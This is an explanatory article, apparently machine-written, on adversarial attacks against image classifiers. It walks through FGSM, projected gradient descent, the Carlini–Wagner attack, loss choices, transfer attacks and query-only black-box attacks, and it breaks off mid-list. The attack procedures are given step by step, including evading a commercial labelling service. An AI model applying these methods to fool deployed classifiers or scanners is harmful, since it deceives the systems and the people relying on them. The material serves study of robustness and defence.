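# Adversarial attacks on deep neural networks: how they are computed and why defences are hard to scale

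## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig with a faint layer of noise added. A person still sees only a pig, but the network labels the picture an airliner. An attacker calculated the noise to cause this error, and random noise of the same strength would rarely have changed the label.

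The network here is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. These networks do very well on ordinary pictures, so adversarial examples are not just the mistakes of weak classifiers. In the 2015 round of the yearly competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the winning network had an error rate of 3.57%, against about 5% for a trained human, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). An error meant that the right label was not among the network's top five.

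Some people, such as malware writers who want a scanner to pass their files, have a motive to exploit such errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also gives a reason to study them that doesn't involve an attacker. Random testing makes it very hard to tell a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, because a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case can find it.

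### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, which programs usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a list x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A classifier is a function f that turns x into one score, called a logit, for each class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

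The loss measures how wrong a network's answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 if that probability is 99%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training images. Each adjustment uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

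But the loss depends on the picture as well as on the weights. An attacker can hold the weights still and take the gradient with respect to the input instead. For the small image above this is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value, and each gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value grew. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, supplies this list cheaply too. Mądry and colleagues write the two problems in nearly the same form, with θ for the weights and y for the correct label:

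- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attacking: choose a change δ, from a set Δ of allowed changes, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

### How large a change counts as small

Without the set Δ, the attack would be trivial. An attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner, and the network would correctly label it an airliner. Researchers usually define Δ with a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm allowed.

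Much of the evidence about attacks and defences comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The benchmark version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

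Each dataset has a customary budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* took its budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. These budgets were still standard when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models.

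The two norms allow different attacks. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Within the ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little without a norm and an ε.

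### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a change as small as 3% to each value can matter because there are so many values. A linear score is enough to show this.

Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive it answers "cat", and if negative, "dog". Suppose that every weight is 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε. One such move adds only ε × 0.05, about 0.0016, to the score. But all 3,072 moves push the same way, so the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

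8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 4.8

A two-class model of this sort commonly turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Moving an image's score from −2.4 to +2.4 therefore raises the probability the model gives "cat" from 8% to 92%.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. If the attacker flips a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is ε × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.09, which is 55 times smaller than the deliberate shift. The gap widens with the number of values. With 150,528 weights of the same size, a deliberate change within the smaller ImageNet budget of 4/255 would still shift the score by about 118.

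Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Their ε was 0.25, much larger than the budgets above, but these digits are almost pure black and white and people could still read them. Deep networks are not linear overall, and researchers have proposed several other explanations for their weakness. Still, the arithmetic makes it much less puzzling that an invisible change can have a large effect.

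### What the attacker wants, may do and knows

Croce and colleagues define an attack as successful if δ belongs to Δ and the highest logit of f(x + δ) belongs to a class other than y. This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong label y\*, chosen in advance. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where C is the classifier's final answer, an untargeted attack needs C(x + δ) ≠ y and a targeted attack needs C(x + δ) = y\*. The targeted attack is more demanding whenever there are more than two classes. On ImageNet, it must produce one specific label out of 999 wrong ones.

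A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge, though many black-box threat models let the attacker submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the attacker has full knowledge. They borrow this rule from cryptography, where designers keep the keys secret but assume the enemy knows the algorithm.

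Researchers disagree about whether small changes are the right ones to study. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example more widely, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some original. They argue that most papers on defences study a toy game with no link to a specific security problem. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will notice but won't mind, so a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value is irrelevant here.

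Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against real attackers, who are less constrained, so the problem of tiny changes is worth solving first. This seems right, but a model's success against changes within a norm limit is evidence of robustness only within that limit.

### The discovery in 2013

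Spammers had been evading filters for years before anyone attacked a deep network, and researchers had worked out how to evade linear classifiers and a few related types. Two papers from 2013 went further. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They limited how far the altered input could be from the original and used gradients to search within that limit. They tested this on malicious PDF detectors that counted keywords in a file, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

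Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, in good part because the gradient search was weak. The networks' scores were nearly flat around many of the malicious files, so the search had little slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and demonstrated them in large image classifiers. They looked for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the classifier return a chosen label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an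 8-bit pixel's range.

Szegedy and colleagues compared computed changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. Many of the images with computed changes also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

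### Clean and robust accuracy

A classifier is usually scored by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which makes it impractical for large networks. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. Attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which there is a proof that the classifier is correct under every change in Δ, and it is often well below the measured robust accuracy.

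RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of the work of Croce and colleagues, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its last entry for CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet-28-10 with no defence. This network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at ε = 8/255, so the attacks found a successful change for essentially every test image it had classified correctly.

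Defences do help. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison average 53.44% accuracy under the same budget, and the top network on the leaderboard reaches 73.71%. But Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the problem unsolved more than ten years after its discovery and judge human vision to be still far more robust than any network.

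## How does an attacker compute an input that gets a chosen wrong label?

A white-box attacker searches for an adversarial example by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. With t for the wrong label that the attacker wants, researchers pose the problem in two ways:

- Smallest change: choose δ to minimise ‖δ‖, on condition that the classifier answers t for x + δ.
- Largest loss within a budget: choose δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), as before. To get t rather than just any wrong label, the attacker minimises loss(θ, x + δ, t) instead.

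Either way, x + δ must still be an image, with every value between 0 and 1.

Solving the smallest-change problem exactly would also solve the budget problem, because an attack can succeed within a budget of ε if and only if the smallest successful change has size at most ε. But testing robustness only requires checking whether some successful change fits within the budget, so robust training and the leaderboards mostly use the budget version.

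The attacks below apply gradient methods to a smooth substitute for the predicted label, usually cross-entropy, and check the label afterwards. They need a substitute because the label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the image and jumps only at a boundary, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Much of the difference between weak and strong attacks comes from the choice of substitute.

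### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues started from the smallest-change problem and replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c × ‖δ‖ + loss(θ, x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the image close to the original, the second moves it towards the chosen label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the change is too small to alter the label. If c is too small, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest change that produces the chosen label.

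The attack is named after its solver, L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. A variant of L-BFGS can keep each pixel value within its limits. The attack is targeted, since t appears in the formula, and it produced the "ostriches" described earlier. It only approximates the smallest change, because the loss of a deep network is not convex. If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no low point except the lowest, the attack would find the true smallest change. The attack is also slow, because each image needs several full optimisations.

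### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues gave up on finding the smallest change and took a single step of fixed size. Their fast gradient sign method is the exact solution to a simplified problem. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Close to x, the loss roughly follows a straight-line approximation:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This is a linear score with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best change under an ℓ∞ budget is the one from the cat-and-dog example. The attacker raises each value by ε where gᵢ is positive and lowers it by ε where gᵢ is negative:

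δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

The approximate loss then rises by ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step has length ε and points along the gradient itself.

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label t and moves the input against it, to x − ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, t)). The targeted and untargeted versions each require one forward and one backward pass through the network.

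The method is exact for a two-class linear model, where the loss always rises as the score for the correct class falls. For a deep network, it assumes that the loss is roughly linear over the whole step, which may not hold. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the method often works anyway. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

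Longer steps don't help the attacker much. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked the ImageNet network Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images. A single step with ε = 2, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, halved its accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32, where the noise is obvious.

### Projected gradient descent

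Kurakin and colleagues made the attack more effective within the same limit ε by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Each step changed each pixel value by 1 out of 255, and any value more than ε from the original was moved back to that limit. Their rule for choosing the number of steps gives ten at ε = 8. They also introduced a targeted version that aims at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They wanted more interesting mistakes, since an untargeted attack on ImageNet often just makes the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

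Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). It goes as follows:

1. Start at x⁰ = x + a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xᵏ.
3. Take a step of size α: xᵏ + α × sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xᵏ, y)). For a targeted attack, subtract the step and use t in place of y.
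4. Project the result, meaning move it to the nearest allowed image, and call this xᵏ⁺¹.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times. Then, if there is computing time left, begin again from another random start.

Projection is easy for the usual norms. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a pixel value that began at 0.600 may end anywhere from 0.569 to 0.631, and the attacker clips any value outside that range to its nearest end. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. The random start matters because the gradient at the original image may point in a poor direction, and the attacker can try again from a new random start.

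Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. At ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under one step of the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same each time, so the ten-point difference between the attacks reflects only how hard the attacker searched. PGD has changed little since. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 in training and forty in most tests.

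### An example with three classes

A toy classifier shows how a step can be too long. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with these scores:

- A = 2x₁
- B = 2x₂
- C = x₁ + x₂ + 0.05

The original input is (0.6, 0.4), which the model labels A, and the attacker wants it labelled C. The obvious plan is to raise C − A, which equals x₂ − x₁ + 0.05. Its gradient is (−1, +1) everywhere, so each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount.

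| Input | How the attacker got there | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | original | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.05 | A |
| (0.55, 0.45) | one step of 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | A |
| (0.50, 0.50) | two steps of 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | C |
| (0.45, 0.55) | one step of 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.05 | B |

Two small steps reach the target, but one step of 0.15 overshoots it. The straight-line approximation of C − A is exact here, and C is higher than A at the end of the long step, but B has risen faster than either and is now the highest. C is highest only where x₁ and x₂ are within 0.05 of each other, a narrow band between the regions of A and B.

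For an untargeted attack, the long step succeeds because B is also a wrong label. This is a large part of why one-step attacks look much better when any error counts. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried the fast gradient sign method on Inception v3 and let it use whatever ε worked. It always found some wrong label, but it reached a randomly chosen label for only 2% of images and the least likely label for none. The iterated version by Kurakin and colleagues reached these targets for 99% and 98% of images. A single step of 0.1 would have worked in the toy example, but in a real network the line that leaves the original image along the gradient's signs usually seems to miss the target region.

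### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the smallest-change problem and rebuilt the L-BFGS attack part by part. Their ℓ2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

Here c multiplies the loss rather than the distance, and f is a margin loss computed from the logits z:

f(x′) = max( (largest zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first part is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. The function f is positive while any class scores higher than t, and falls to zero when t ties with the highest of them. The number κ sets how large a lead t should have. With κ = 0 a bare win is enough, while with κ = 5 the attack continues to increase the target's lead until it reaches 5. Once f reaches its minimum of −κ, its gradient is zero, so the optimiser only shortens δ.

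In the toy example, this loss is the score of C's strongest rival, either A or B, minus the score of C. At (0.6, 0.4) the strongest rival is A, and f = 1.20 − 1.05 = 0.15. At (0.45, 0.55) it is B, f = 0.05, and the direction that lowers f is (+1, −1), back towards the band where C wins. An attacker who looked only at C − A would keep moving away from that band.

The other new part is a change of variables. Instead of adjusting the pixels and then clipping them to the range from 0 to 1, the attacker writes

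x + δ = ½ × (tanh(w) + 1)

and adjusts w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the image is valid whatever w is. Clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and this substitution avoids the problem. Carlini and Wagner used such an optimiser, Adam, for up to 10,000 steps at each of 20 values of c. They chose these values by binary search, looking for the smallest c that still gave a success. Finally they rounded the pixels to whole numbers out of 255, and repaired the attack one pixel value at a time if rounding had weakened it.

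The attack reached its target every time on all three datasets. On Inception v3, the average ℓ2 length of the change was 0.32 when any wrong label would do, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class, so a chosen label required a change several times larger than an arbitrary one. The method is often 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but it never takes more than a few minutes per image.

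### Why the choice of loss matters

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses, each with three ways of keeping pixels in range, on 1,000 attacks against a classifier of handwritten digits. Two of the losses used the margin between the target and its strongest rival. When the margin was computed from logits, the attack reached a random target every time. When it was computed from probabilities, the attack succeeded 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but the average length of the change was 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin in logits. Using a change of variables to keep pixels in range mattered much less than the choice of loss, since ordinary projection did about equally well (3.41) with the margin in logits.

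Their explanation is that no single value of the constant c suits the whole search when the loss is based on probabilities. At the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely responds to small changes, so the loss has a tiny gradient, about 2⁻²⁰ on average in their measurements. Near the adversarial example, the gradient is about 2⁻¹, half a million times larger. A c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large near the end, and the search continues without regard to distance. The logits change much more evenly during the search.

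PGD has no such constant, but cross-entropy can let it down too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient that an untargeted attack follows, where pᵢ is the probability of class i:

∇ₓ loss = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, p_y − 1 and all the other pᵢ are close to zero, so the gradient is nearly zero too. For example, if the correct logit is 5 higher than that of a single rival, the rival's probability is about 0.0067, which is small but usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer to any image, but it increases the gap to 500 and reduces the rival's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed gradient is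 zero and gives PGD no direction for its next step.

A targeted loss should work better. With t in place of y, the formula still contains −∇ₓ zₜ and +∇ₓ z_y with weights close to 1 when the network is sure of y. But this doesn't help if the program rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner found this kind of failure on networks trained with defensive distillation, which had made the logits roughly 80 times larger. The L-BFGS attack stalled on these networks but worked again with the margin loss. Croce and Hein saw the untargeted failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

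The margin loss keeps its gradient, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest zᵢ with i ≠ y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

This ratio doesn't change when the same constant is added to all the logits or when they are all multiplied by the same positive constant. For a targeted attack, zₜ replaces the largest wrong logit, and the denominator becomes z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. Across 43 defended networks, average robust accuracy under the same search was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with this ratio.

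That search was PGD with an automatic step size, which Croce and Hein devised because a fixed step can also spoil an attack. In the toy example, with steps of 0.15 and the margin loss, the attacker moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55) and back again, endlessly. Croce and Hein's method begins with steps of 2ε to explore the whole budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best value has stalled. With cross-entropy, this beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. The method became part of AutoAttack.

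No loss function is best for every network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average but worse than cross-entropy in some cases. Switching from one to the other during a single run produced stronger attacks than using either alone.

### Why a local search works at all

All these methods are local, meaning that they choose each step using the slope of the loss at the current image. The loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the image, so following the slope upward does not always lead to the highest point, and an attack could in principle get stuck on any of a great many smaller peaks. In practice, the attacks succeed far more often than this would suggest.

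One reason is that the attacker only needs a point past the boundary, not the top, and there may be many such points within the budget. Another is that networks are fairly close to linear over short distances, so a gradient computed at the start is a good guide to what lies further along. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the logit of the target class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

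Theory supports this for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the claim in its title by showing that most such networks behave almost linearly over large regions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. It also notes that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces can explain why adversarial examples exist near almost every input, but not why a simple algorithm finds them so easily. Near-linearity would explain why they are easy to find. Because trained networks are not random, these proofs show that near-linearity is a possible explanation for them, but not that it is the full one.

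There is evidence that networks are only approximately linear around an image. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If a network were linear around an image, the image and its adversarial version would share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they don't, and that a path in the direction of the fast gradient sign method crosses many more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since a function can pass through many pieces and still be nearly straight overall, as Carlini and Wagner's logits were. But the finding does fit the better results of multi-step attacks, which *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) takes as a sign that networks are not entirely linear at a medium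 scale. The gradient is a good enough guide for a short step, after which the attacker has to recompute it.

### A hundred thousand restarts

To examine the peaks of the loss, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Around each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an ordinary network and for one trained to be robust.

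For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. The searches ended at different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the changes that led to them were nearly at right angles to one another. Between two peaks the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the loss seems to have a great many separate peaks of similar height, and a search that stops at one would gain little by reaching another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do significantly better than PGD.

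They also noted that the experiment can't rule out isolated peaks that are much higher. If a search climbs such a peak only from starting points that fill a millionth of the allowed region, 100,000 random starts will all miss it about 90% of the time. Even a box that covers 99% of the allowed range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total volume, so a millionth is not especially small here. Ten images are also a small sample, and similar losses don't guarantee similar labels, since a slightly higher peak may cross the boundary when the others don't. On the robust MNIST network, going from one start to twenty lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

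*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how every random restart of an attack can fail. Suppose the attacker can change one input value and there are two wrong classes. Lowering the value makes class 2 score higher than the correct class, while raising it brings class 1 closer to the correct class but never past it within the budget. An untargeted search on the margin loss moves towards whichever class is favoured on the side where it starts, so it fails if it starts on class 1's side. With two random starts, it succeeds 75% of the time if the sides are equally wide, and less often if class 2's side is narrower. A targeted search for class 2 lowers the value from any starting point.

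Their remedy is to target each wrong class in turn, using the difference between its logit and the correct class's. They proved that this finds the best attack if the network is exactly linear within the budget and the allowed region is convex, as it is for the usual norms. On robust CIFAR-10 networks, one start per class did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. Mądry's group had published a CIFAR-10 network as a challenge, with a listed accuracy of 45.21% under PGD. Combining targeted and ordinary searches lowered this to 44.03%, a small drop, so the conjecture was nearly right for this network. On the group's MNIST network, which is much less linear around its test images, ordinary PGD with 1,800 starts did slightly better than the targeted version.

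Measuring how far such attacks fall short of the optimum requires computing the smallest change that works exactly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for a digit classifier with only 72 hidden neurons. They ran 90 targeted ℓ∞ attacks with the Carlini–Wagner method, and the exact solver finished on 38 of them. In those 38, the attack's changes were on average about 12% larger than necessary. In many instances, though, the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a worse local minimum. A small first step towards the exact solution corrected the search, but random first steps did not help much.

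## Can an attack work without access to the model?

The attacks described so far need the model's weights, which companies often keep secret. An attacker can manage without them by computing the change on a different model, or by sending the secret model many images and learning from its answers.

### Transfer from public models

The altered images that Szegedy and colleagues created often fooled other networks too, an effect researchers call transfer. An attacker can exploit it by using a public model to compute a change to an image, then submitting the altered image to the secret model.

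Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested whether images altered to fool one network also fool others. They used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They attacked one network at a time and gave the altered images to the other four. When the attack aimed for any wrong label, their accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. But when it aimed for a specific wrong label, the other networks gave that label to at most 4% of the images.

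Their remedy was to attack several networks at once. If pᵢ(t) is the probability that network i gives to the chosen label t for the altered image, the attacker solves

minimise −log( (p₁(t) + p₂(t) + p₃(t) + p₄(t)) / 4 )

A change that fools four different networks probably exploits something they have in common, and a fifth network may well share it. Liu and colleagues held out each of the five networks in turn and attacked the other four. The held-out network gave the attacker's chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images. When the attack aimed only for any wrong label, the held-out network's accuracy was at most 6%.

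Liu and colleagues also attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, its training data or its full list of labels. Of the targeted images computed on four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% got labels close to the chosen one. For images computed on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. They judged these matches by eye.

All these changes were large by later standards. On the 0-to-255 scale for pixel values, the root-mean-square change was about 23 in the single-network attacks and about 30 in the targeted attacks on four networks. A budget of 8/255 would limit it to 8.

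Transfer is a little surprising, because Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are nearly at right angles to one another. But when they plotted the labels of five networks on a flat slice through the space around one image, the boundaries of the correct class lined up well. A long enough step along one network's gradient therefore left the correct region of all five.

### Robust models as a source of attacks

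Some public models are better for this purpose than others. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether training a network on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, also makes it more useful to an attacker. They assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained ("robust") version. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures to compute untargeted changes to 2,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/255. They then applied these changes to eight larger architectures, using both versions of every architecture, small and large. The table shows the average accuracy of the target networks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

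| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching to a robust source model helps far more against robust targets than against ordinary ones, where the gain is only about six points and doesn't hold for every pair. For example, attacks computed on the ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the larger DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while attacks computed on the robust DenseNet121 reduced it only to 12.0%.

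Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on features that many models share. In the paper's maps of which pixels influence the answer, a robust network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. The explanation is plausible, but a few such maps are weak evidence for it. The robust networks had also trained against changes of only 2/255, and an attack of 16/255 is eight times larger. The result therefore doesn't show that attacks transfer easily between robust networks within the budget they trained for.

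### Querying the model

An attacker who can submit images and read the scores can estimate the gradient. The obvious way is to nudge one pixel value at a time, but at two queries per value a single gradient for an ImageNet image would take 301,056 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead nudged all the values at once in random directions. For each direction u, they queried x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number. If the chosen label t is more probable at x + σu, then u is a good direction to move in, and the size of the difference indicates how good. They averaged over n directions:

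gradient ≈ 1/(2σn) × Σ [p(t at x + σuᵢ) − p(t at x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

This estimate takes the place of the true gradient in PGD.

Some services return only the top label and its score, so the attacker can't see the score of t until t is the top label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target class and gradually reduced how far it could differ from the original image, keeping t as the top label throughout. If the service returns no scores, the attacker can add slight random noise to many copies of the image and use the share still labelled t as a substitute score.

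*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering the colour values by the full ε. At every step it picks a square at a random position and resets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with one sign per colour channel. It keeps the new square only if the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Squares suit the many image networks whose first layer applies small square filters. On one ImageNet network, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random. On another, the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks.

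Random search also works where gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5 to attack an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. PGD, which follows gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0% with 100 random starts, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 2.4%. This is a good reason to include Square Attack in AutoAttack, even though an evaluator normally has the model's weights.

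When only labels are visible, the attacker can also walk along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The earlier Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the wanted label and tries random steps towards the original, keeping those that preserve the label. Every rejected step costs a query and contributes nothing to the search. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of the rejections too:

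1. Move from the wrongly labelled image towards the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is only just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Add many small random changes to this image and query each result.
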